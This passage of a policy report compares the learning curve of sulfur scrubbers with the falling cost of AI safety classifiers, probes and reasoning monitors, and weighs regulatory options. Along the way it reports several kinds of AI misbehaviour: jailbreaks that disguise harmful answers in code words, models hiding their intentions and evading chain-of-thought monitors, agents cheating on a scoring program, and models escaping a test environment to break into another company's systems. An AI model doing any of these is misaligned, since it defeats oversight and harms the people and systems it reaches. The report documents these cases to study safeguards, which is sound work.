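Continuous monitoring left some doubt about whether plants were complying. China tightened its emission limits again, with a deadline of July 2014. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared readings from chimney instruments with satellite measurements. The instruments recorded a 13.9 percent fall in sulfur dioxide concentrations after the deadline, but the satellite data showed a fall about half as large on average.

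Satellites measure the air over a whole area, including pollution from factories and homes, so a smaller fall was to be expected. But Karplus and colleagues also found that the two sources agreed less in places where the limits had tightened most, which the wider coverage doesn't easily explain. Plants in those places had more to gain from false readings. Still, both sources show that emissions fell, though by different amounts.

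India dropped most of a similar requirement, partly because of cost. In December 2015 the environment ministry set sulfur dioxide limits for coal plants and gave existing plants two years to meet them. It then postponed the deadline repeatedly, and in July 2025 it exempted most plants, keeping a firm requirement mainly for those near Delhi and other large cities. Officials cited the expense for electricity customers and the low sulfur content of Indian coal. Low-sulfur coal does weaken the case for scrubbers, but half a century after they came on the market, decades of learning elsewhere had not made them cheap enough to remove the objection to their cost.

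### Forecasts for carbon capture

In the climate model that Rubin and colleagues described, a 12 percent learning rate for carbon capture greatly reduced the carbon tax needed in 2050. It also roughly doubled the amount of carbon captured and stored by 2100, compared with constant costs. Learning has such a large effect in the model because cheaper equipment leads companies to install more of it, which lowers the cost again.

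The same feedback makes the forecast fragile, because if companies don't build the first plants, the equipment never becomes cheaper and later plants don't follow. Scrubbers got past this stage because the law required companies to cut emissions while the equipment was still expensive and unreliable. The forecast depended instead on a carbon tax high enough to make capture worthwhile, and on the assumption that governments everywhere would cut emissions in the cheapest way available.

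Carbon capture also adds much more than a scrubber to the cost of generating electricity at a new coal plant. Xu and colleagues cite estimates of 43 to 91 percent for capture, while a scrubber adds about 11 percent. If the whole extra cost of capture fell by 12 percent with each doubling of capacity, it would take almost eleven doublings to get from 43 percent down to 11. An industry that started with one gigawatt would need about 1,700 gigawatts, nearly twice the combined coal-fired capacity of China and the United States in 2007. Starting from 91 percent, it would take more than sixteen doublings.

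Even this is optimistic, because the 12 percent rate applies only to capital cost. Capture equipment also uses a lot of the plant's energy, and chemistry limits how far engineers can reduce that. But carbon capture would be worth having if it cost less than other ways of avoiding the same emissions, such as replacing the coal plant, even if it never became as cheap as a scrubber.

Very few power companies have built carbon capture. The Boundary Dam plant in Saskatchewan began capturing carbon dioxide from one of its coal units in 2014, and Petra Nova in Texas followed in 2017. Petra Nova sold its carbon dioxide to an oil field, which used it to extract more oil, and the project stopped in 2020 after oil prices collapsed. By the end of that year, Boundary Dam was the only large coal plant still capturing its carbon dioxide, whereas in the model, learning had already lowered the required carbon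 tax by 24 percent in 2020. Petra Nova restarted in 2023.

Two projects with different owners, designs and sizes are not enough to estimate a learning rate, so this does not show that the forecast rate was wrong. The forecast failed at an earlier step, predicting how much equipment companies would install. EPA tried to create a market in 2024 with a rule that would have required coal plants planning to run beyond 2038 to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide from 2032. In June 2025, the agency proposed repealing the rule. Vendors deciding whether to invest in capture equipment had to consider that the law might change before the first order arrived, as developers of dry scrubbers had learned in 1990.

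## 2025 and 2026: what AI safety techniques cost and what has lowered the cost

Safety overhead is the computing, staff time, delay or lost usefulness that comes with using a safety technique. AI developers publish figures for only some of these, and they rarely measure the same technique twice. The best-documented exception is a set of filters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built to stop people from getting help with weapons. The computing these filters need fell by about 96 percent in a year.

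### One-off and continuing costs

Developing a safety technique is a one-off cost, like building a scrubber. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a way to keep a model safe when customers retrain it, and estimates that each training step takes about four times as much computing as a step of ordinary safety training. The provider pays for this training once, and the model costs no more to use afterwards.

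The computing a safety technique uses each time it runs is an operating cost, like a scrubber's limestone and electricity. If a technique costs F to develop and c each time it runs, its average cost over N requests is F/N + c. A popular model answers so many requests that c is usually larger than F/N. But a scrubber lasts for decades, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after its predecessor. If a technique has to be adapted to each new model, the developer pays part of F again every time.

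Models also become less useful when they refuse harmless requests, a continuing loss that appears in no budget. It resembles the La Cygne plant's loss of electricity sales because its scrubber couldn't handle all the gas. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as the usefulness that a model loses on harmless requests because of safety training. Measuring it requires a comparison with the same model before that training. Otherwise, safety training would seem to have caused a weakness in some language that the model always had.

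Staff time belongs in both categories, because people test a technique before launch and investigate its alerts afterwards. Delay before release is a one-off cost, like the interest a power company pays while its scrubber is being built. In 2026 OpenAI tightened security for work on its Astra models and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to safer systems. Delay can also continue after release. OpenAI warned that extra security checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems (Bensinger 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

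Researchers have no agreed way to add these costs together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for the difficulty of implementing a technique plus any loss of general ability, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low safety tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of such trade-offs measure different aspects under different test conditions.

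### Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safety training, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, defended against jailbreaks with classifiers, which are separate language models trained to recognize harmful text. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from the list, and software translated, reworded and disguised them. In the finished system, one classifier read each request, and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off.

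In automated tests, the model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 requests.

The paper's best-known result comes from an early prototype, which human testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far more requests, so the low refusal rate was measured on a different version.

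A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two-classifier design with three successors. Attackers had learned to make the model answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings," so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier," which reads the answer together with the request.

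This was more expensive to run, so they next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one screens everything and passes about the most suspicious 10 percent to the large one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers a model already computes while writing its answer.

| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
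|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50 percent more computing than the original design. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic describes it as a drop from 23.7 percent extra computing to roughly 1 percent, if the new system guarded Claude Opus 4. The percentage depends on the model's size, because the same classifier adds proportionally less computing to a larger model.

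The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that they fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests. But in the 2026 comparison the older design refused only 0.073 percent, so the drop was about a third, and adding the probe raised refusals slightly. Developers also choose how suspicious a classifier must be before it blocks a request, so they can lower refusals by accepting more risk. Most of the fall from 0.38 percent probably came from retraining or resetting the older design, not from the three new designs.

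Protection seems to have improved, but testers found too few serious jailbreaks to be sure: 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first system and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. If the last system had been as weak as the first, they would have expected to find 3.7, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The questions, the testers' rewards and the protected models also changed between rounds. Still, the results make it unlikely that protection got much worse, so the reduction in computing was a real saving.

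### Why the classifiers became cheaper

The published figures make it possible to split the saving into steps.

| Change | Effect on computing | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reading request and answer together | 1.5 times as much | Research, in response to new attacks |
| Newer classifier model and more efficient software | About 3 times less | General progress in AI, and engineering |
| Small classifier in front of the large one | About 1.8 times less | Research |
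| Probe instead of the small classifier | About 8 times less | Research |

The last step saved so much because the small classifier had become the main expense. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so using it on every request and the large one on 10 percent of them cost about 43 percent (33 + 10) as much as using the large one on every request. The probe costs almost nothing and passes only 5.5 percent of requests to the large classifier, so the total falls to about 5.5 percent. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

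Research inside the company accounts for most of the reduction. But the threefold saving from newer models and software resembles the outside progress that can make a scrubber learning curve look too steep, because Anthropic would have wanted more efficient models even if it had no classifiers. These figures measure computing rather than dollars, so they don't reflect cheaper chips, and the cost in dollars may have fallen by more than 96 percent or by less.

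Practice helped by showing researchers what to fix. Attacks on the first system exposed its weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues write that its refusals and the computation it required had limited its practical use. They ran the final system on a month of real traffic to measure how often it would refuse.

These figures aren't enough to calculate a learning rate, because Anthropic has not published how many requests the classifiers have handled. But the reduction came mainly from researchers redesigning the classifiers, and ordinary learning is unlikely to explain a fall this large. At the scrubbers' rate of 11 percent per doubling, a 29-fold reduction would take almost 29 doublings, or several hundred million times as much use.

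The original demand for classifiers came from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues describe their work as part of the company's commitments under that policy. Anthropic therefore had a reason to use classifiers even while they were expensive, as power companies did with scrubbers. But the policy alone doesn't explain the savings, because a company that runs a filter on every request has a financial reason to make it cheaper, whatever led the company to adopt it.

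### Monitoring for misuse at Google and OpenAI

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found similar savings from using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model given the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the language model only when the probe's result was uncertain worked better than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

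These figures show that the savings from probes weren't limited to Anthropic, but they compare different methods at the same date, so they don't show a cost falling over time. Google has since started using probes in its Gemini models, and its researchers built partly on methods Anthropic had published.

Probes trained on short requests did poorly on long ones, and training them on long ones raised the training cost more than tenfold. The researchers designed new probes that avoid most of that expense, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their requests to get through.

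OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning, in which a model checks content against a written policy, took up to 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. At 16 percent, it adds about 19 percent to the computing used for everything else. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. This sounds like learning by doing, but without a later figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much computing it saves.

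### Safety training and the cost of research

No published series tracks the cost of making a model safe through training. The best recent evidence concerns the cost of inventing new training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to invent methods for reducing ten known kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

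Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small model on a single high-end chip. A separate program scored the result and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's scores and keep trying for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

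For comparison, 28 human safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. Five agents would therefore cost about $130 for 6.4 hours and $960 for a full 48-hour run. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the chips, which a typical run would have used for about 75 hours to test roughly 150 methods.

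The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

The approach was also tested on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent about 60 hours choosing its training data. The result scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The winning data contained about 2,400 examples, while two published training programs for other models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or AI comparisons. However, those programs had broader aims, and the early version of Opus had already received some safety training.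 Sonnet was also trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent.

The saving here comes from more capable AI models, which can replace expensive human labor. This lowers the one-off cost of developing a technique but not the cost of running it. It also adds some overhead, because the researchers needed other AI systems to watch for cheating. Of the 1,601 methods the agents submitted, 39 (2.4 percent) involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

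The method also depends on having a good test for the agents to aim at, so somebody still has to notice new kinds of misbehavior and work out how to measure them. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and an agent could not try 150 solutions to such a problem in 48 hours.

### Testing before release

Most published figures on testing before release are hours and bounties, which don't form a cost series. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Their best estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system in the 2026 paper, but the lower figure doesn't mean testing became cheaper, because the system and the rules were different.

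Better protection can make testing more expensive. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate of attacks is below a given level, testers need about 3 divided by that rate in attempts, all of which must fail. Showing that a system beats the first classifiers' rate of 18.7 per million would take about 160,000 failed attempts, compared with about 600,000 for the last one's rate of 5.1 per million.

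Automation may lower the cost of each attempt. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a legal paper, expects AI systems to take over much of the work of attacking models, running standard tests and writing reports. It also notes that some testing needs people and that automation can't shorten a fixed waiting period. For example, a mandatory six-month wait before distributing a model would cost the developer just as much even if the tests became cheaper.

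### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that plans to cheat on a task were often explicit in the models' reasoning.

The second model requires additional computing, and Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the total cost. OpenAI also advised developers not to train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, because models then learned to hide their intentions. It acknowledged that such training might improve performance in the short run, so developers who follow the advice may give up some performance.

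No published series shows whether this kind of monitoring has become cheaper, and in September 2026 it became harder. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. One test measured how often models could alter their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives success rates of 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra.

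OpenAI cautioned that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests that told the model to evade them. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so a model can behave better even as it becomes harder to check.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't readable text, though OpenAI researchers called the resulting alarm undue. If the report is right, a design that made the model cheaper to run may also have made it harder to monitor.

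The problem remained in November 2026. OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Why a constant job is hard to define

Researchers could compare scrubbers from different decades by pricing each one for the same plant, coal and removal rate. To compare AI monitors the same way, they would have to hold constant the model, its tasks, the attackers and the share of misbehavior caught. All of these change quickly, and some change in response to the monitor. Sulfur dioxide doesn't adapt to a scrubber, but people look for ways around a filter, and a model may be able to disguise its reasoning.

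Suppose that monitoring a thousand tasks costs c, that m of the tasks involve misbehavior, and that the monitor catches a share d of those. The cost of each catch is:

c / (m × d)

If a monitor's computing cost halves but the share of misbehavior it catches falls from 90 to 30 percent, each catch costs 50 percent more. The cost per catch also rises if the model's behavior improves, because there is less misbehavior to catch. Neither cost figure is enough without a separate measure of how much misbehavior the monitor misses, which is hardest to obtain when the model is good at hiding its misbehavior.

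Researchers could run old and new techniques on the same model and report what each costs at the same level of protection. Cunningham and colleagues came fairly close to this, but the model they protected changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. They argued that the first change mattered little because protection depends mainly on the classifier. That argument is weaker for monitors that read a model's reasoning, because their protection depends on what the model writes.

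Developers may be able to make the reasoning easier to monitor again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes extra training that substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The training also helped monitors predict the behavior of ordinary models on three sets of tests. If the training works on the most capable models, developers would pay for part of their monitoring during training, and a cost series that counted only the monitor's own computing would miss that part.

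## Whether a mandate could make AI safety techniques cheaper

The argument for a mandate has four steps. A law requires AI developers to reach some level of safety, which gives them a reason to buy or build safety techniques. Lasting demand attracts suppliers. Developers then use the techniques every day, and people learn from that practice how to do the same job for less money. Scrubbers went through all four steps, with considerable help from public research.

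Few people seem to have argued that a mandate could make AI safety techniques cheaper. Some supporters of AI regulation cite environmental law as evidence that rules can prompt invention, but nobody appears to have applied the scrubber cost record to AI safety techniques. Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington think tank, gives the usual short account of scrubbers, which is that the 1977 Amendments spurred the development of commercially viable equipment by about 1980. AI differs from coal power at every step of the argument.

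### Measuring what the law requires

EPA could require 90 percent removal because instruments can measure the sulfur dioxide entering and leaving a scrubber. AI safety has no agreed measure like this. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning terms such as "dangerous capabilities" into workable requirements is hard and sometimes not technically feasible. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A developer can therefore appear to be making its models safer when it is only making them more capable.

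Among AI safety techniques, filters that block help with weapons come closest to being a product whose performance can be measured. A rule could limit the number of successful attacks per million attempts and the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. It would need both limits because a filter that blocked every request would meet the first but make the model useless. The regulator would have to keep changing the questions and the attackers, since developers would soon learn to pass a fixed test.

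The courts accepted imperfect evidence for scrubbers. Anthropic's classifiers could plausibly pass the D.C. Circuit's 1973 test of reasonable reliability, efficiency and cost, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would do worse on that test, because it is less dependable with the newest models. A rule requiring developers to keep that reasoning easy to monitor would be technology-forcing in the strict sense.

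### Few buyers and few outside vendors

A scrubber vendor could sell to dozens of power companies, but far fewer companies build the most capable AI models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have covered about five companies.

These companies also build most of their own safety techniques. A probe, for instance, needs access to the numbers inside a model, and developers have good reason to keep those from outsiders. An internal team can cut costs, as Anthropic's did, but it doesn't have to underbid a rival, and it can't use what it learns from one customer to serve the next, as a scrubber vendor could.

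*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes creating outside suppliers by law. Governments would set the goals and require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would develop the technical methods. This would probably produce an industry that tests and oversees models, but it's less clear that it would make safeguards cheaper, because developers would still build those.

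An industry with few suppliers could also charge high prices, as American scrubber buyers found when they received only one or two bids. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that regulators should approve compliance software only when several vendors offer it.

The market would be much larger if the law also covered companies that adapt a general model for a particular use, such as medicine or banking. However, in two mathematical models, a weak rule of this kind can backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a minimum standard that applies only to the adapting companies can lower safety, for example because the original developer may do less safety work if it knows its customers must make up the difference. Appropriate standards for both the developer and the adapting companies can improve both safety and performance.

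*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result for a rule on the finished products. A rule stricter than a certain threshold increases the original developer's safety investment and doesn't reduce anyone else's. A weaker rule can do harm, and one that is too strict may drive the developer out of the market.

These results depend on assumptions about how companies respond, and the second model also assumes that regulators can audit properly. Its policies lower the cost of safety work through subsidies rather than practice, so it doesn't test the scrubber argument. But it points to a risk for that argument, because a developer that leaves the market stops learning.

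### Practice, secrecy and copying

AI developers get more chances to practice than power companies did, because they have to fit their safeguards to a new model every few months. Filters also handle huge numbers of requests, so faults show up quickly.

Some of that practice goes into keeping up with attackers instead of cutting costs, as with Anthropic's more expensive exchange classifier. What engineers learn about one model also may not apply to the next.

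Secrecy makes companies slower to learn from each other. Scrubber engineers could discuss their failures at the SO2 Symposium, but an AI company that publishes the details of a failed filter may help competitors and attackers. Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors breaks antitrust law. Winter and Bullock suggest official guidance or a legal exemption for sharing safety information through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

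Once a company publishes a method, others can copy it cheaply, though copying still takes some work. Google's researchers built partly on Anthropic's published work. They did not have to buy machinery, as a utility installing a scrubber does, but they did have to train probes for their own models.

Easy copying also reduces the reward for inventing. Arbel notes that the developer of a new safety technique pays for the research while its competitors use the result for free. He suggests patents that the owner must license to everyone at a modest royalty. A mandate would make such a license more valuable, because every competitor would need some way to comply. Without patents, each company might wait for another to do the research.

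If one good redesign can spread across the industry, costs can fall without hundreds of installations. Research produced most of the savings in Anthropic's classifiers. A mandate might therefore do more to bring existing techniques to developers that don't use them than to make those techniques cheaper.

### What current laws require

A law can require a developer to disclose information, submit to an audit or reach a set level of performance. The main laws on the most capable AI models mostly require disclosure.

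| Law or bill | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce major risks, document how, and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | House bill under revision |

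These rules cover few companies. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

Disclosure alone creates little demand for safety techniques. Winter and Bullock observe that the state laws mostly make companies produce documents like those they already published voluntarily. Both writers support such laws partly because they burden companies so little. The proposed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

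The EU rules require more. A developer of one of the most capable models has to evaluate it with up-to-date, standardized methods, which creates some demand for testing tools. The developer also has to reduce serious risks, but the law doesn't specify by how much, so the developer can choose a cheap technique and argue that it is sufficient.

Incident reporting rules could increase demand for monitoring, since a developer can report only what it detects. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office, and contrasts the EU rules with American state laws that may not suit such events. But a reporting duty can discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors less finds fewer incidents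 to report. Lawmakers would have to require a minimum level of monitoring to prevent this.

Winter and Bullock recommend audits as the next step. An auditor would check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. This would create work for testers and for engineers who can give outsiders secure access to a model. It would also make it harder for a company to quietly drop a safeguard it had promised. Audits would create demand for a particular technique only if the auditor could reject a weak policy, because otherwise companies could promise less.

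Only a mandate that sets a required level of performance would create the kind of demand that the 1979 standard created for scrubbers. Some advocates want a regulator that can block the release of any model that fails an outside standard. For filters, that standard could be the limit on successful attacks described above. Neither EU law nor the state laws in the table set a required level of performance.

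### Whether companies can count on the rules

Vendors invest when they expect a rule to last, and American AI rules have been unstable. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that federal attempts to override those laws have so far relied on executive actions, not a statute.

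A market created by a mandate can shrink quickly when the law changes. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires notices, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." A company that had built a business around those tests would have lost much of its market.

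The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, 2026, one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November.

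Federal rules became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the states may move even faster. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The prospect of legislation may already be encouraging some AI safety work, as the prospect of an acid rain law encouraged work on pollution control in the 1980s.

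### A worked example with 20 percent overhead

Suppose a safety technique adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run a model, and a mandate then spreads the technique through the industry. The scrubber studies found learning rates of 11 percent for capital cost and 17 percent for labor and maintenance. Neither rate comes from software, so the example is not a forecast, but it shows how much the answer depends on what counts as experience.

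After n doublings at a learning rate of r, the overhead in percent is:

20 × (1 − r)ⁿ

The table applies this to three measures of deployment. The growth figures are invented, but all of them could describe the same two years.

| Measure of deployment | Growth | Doublings | Overhead at 11% | Overhead at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers using the technique | 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| Data-center capacity running protected models | 1 to 16 gigawatts | 4 | 12.5% | 9.5% |
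| Requests screened | 1 billion to 1 trillion | 10 | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The choice of measure affects the result more than the choice between the two learning rates, and the starting point also matters. If the count of requests began with a trial of 1 million, there would be about 20 doublings, and the overhead would fall to 2.0 percent at the lower rate and 0.5 percent at the higher one. Depending on the measure chosen, the same method can show that a mandate would make safety nearly free or hardly any cheaper.

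Data-center capacity is the closest match to the plant capacity used in the capital-cost studies. On that measure, the overhead falls by about 7.5 percentage points at the 11 percent rate, but not all of that drop is due to the mandate. If developers with 40 percent of the capacity would have used the technique anyway, they would have reached 6.4 gigawatts without the law, and the overhead would have fallen to 14.6 percent. The mandate would then account for only about 2 of the 7.5 points.

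The calculation also assumes that every developer learns from all the others. If five equal companies kept their methods secret, each would have only 3.2 gigawatts of experience. Starting from the same 20 percent at its first gigawatt, each would reach 16.4 percent instead of 12.5.

Expressing a technique's overhead as a share of the model's computing can also hide progress. Four doublings at 11 percent would cut the technique's own computing by 37 percent. But if developers also halved the computing that the model itself needs, the overhead would rise from 20 to 25 percent, because the model would have improved faster than the technique.

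In this example, a developer might also cut the cost without any help from competitors. If it spends $1 billion a year running its models, a 20 percent overhead would cost it $200 million a year. Reducing the overhead to 12.5 percent would save $75 million, enough to pay for a substantial research team. A single redesign can also save far more than one would expect from the curve, as Anthropic's switch to probes did.

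### Making the techniques cheaper first

Some technical researchers would rather make safety techniques cheap before anyone requires them. They argue that regulators can't enforce what nobody can measure, and that careful practices don't become standard while they are expensive. Solar power is a popular example because many buyers chose it for its price once it became cheap.

But solar panels produce electricity, which people want to buy, while even a cheap scrubber is mostly an expense to its owner. AI safety techniques fall in between. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Lower costs may be enough to spread protections that customers want, but protections that mainly benefit other people would probably still need a legal requirement or a developer's own commitment, however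 cheap they became.

The case for doing the technical work first is strongest for testing. A thorough evaluation of an AI agent can take skilled people months, and a performance standard is impossible without good tests. EPA's scrubber experiments at Shawnee improved the equipment and also supported a rule, and public money spent on better tests would serve some of the same purpose.

### Waiting for AI to lower compliance costs

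*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that lawmakers pass a law now but have it take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying. Its example is a law against exporting certain dangerous models without permission. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable tool for identifying those models existed. The tool would have to be available to every company on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and wrongly flag or miss no more than 1 percent of models.

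Under such a law, suppliers would know in advance that there will be a market and what price they have to reach. The 1970 Clean Air Act let EPA consider cost when it set limits for new plants, but it didn't set a price that scrubbers had to meet before the limits applied. If it had, the scrubber market might have started years later.

The paper acknowledges that the law could come too late if AI systems gain dangerous abilities before the tool is built. Another problem is that the big AI developers are probably best placed to build the tool, but they could postpone their own regulation by not building it. Outside vendors would have an incentive to build it. The paper also suggests subsidized computing and advance purchase commitments, which would help those vendors.

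Even a 1 percent error rate could raise the cost of complying, because people would have to review the tool's results. If 10 of every 1,000 models were dangerous enough for the law to cover, the tool would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 more.

### Building government capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the staff, information and legal powers they may need later. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and that bad rules are hard to remove. Hiring experts and building secure testing facilities also takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger will be unprepared.

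Requiring developers to report what a safeguard cost, how much it was used and how well it worked would do little to create demand for safety techniques in the short term, but it could produce the missing cost records. After a few years, researchers could tell whether practice was making the safeguard cheaper. EPA was surveying every scrubber in the country within three years of its first standard.

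Waiting to regulate can also become a habit. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, Salib (2025) criticizes writers who agree that catastrophic risks need targeted regulation but oppose the actual bills. The early history of scrubbers partly supports this criticism, because fifteen years of research funding without a requirement produced very few scrubbers in the United States. But the AI bills he defends might not create demand for any particular safeguard either, so passing one might not start the process that made scrubbers cheaper.

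### Rewards instead of mandates

Arbel sees little political support in Washington for mandates, so he proposes rewarding safety instead, through measures such as tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and awards. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, whose tax credit encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. The companies already had money but had neglected these diseases, and the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing it had secured but gave it 1 to 2 percent.

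He also suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services, perhaps 10 percent of the price. If computing makes up half the price of a service, a 20 percent computing overhead would raise the price by about 10 percent, so the credit would roughly cancel the increase. As the overhead fell, certified services would become cheaper than uncertified ones. The credit would apply wherever the service came from, so foreign developers would also have a reason to qualify.

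A mathematical study of technology races, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), supports rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, because strong penalties can suppress useful innovation if the risk turns out to be low. When the risk is high, though, voluntary rewards are weak because the most reckless developer can decline them.

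Rewards depend on good measurements as much as mandates do. If safety scores mostly reflect general ability, a tax credit could pay companies for work they had already planned. Arbel proposes audits to prevent this, and doubts that rich companies would build elaborate schemes to collect modest credits. Arbel is probably right about outright fraud, but a company could claim the credit for ordinary research without any scheme.

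Arbel's favorite precedent is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Volvo's example shows that a company can develop an excellent safety device without a mandate. But seat belts protect the person buying the car, so Volvo could profit from its reputation for safety. Arbel treats rewards as a way to develop techniques that a later mandate could require.

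### Passing the test without providing the protection

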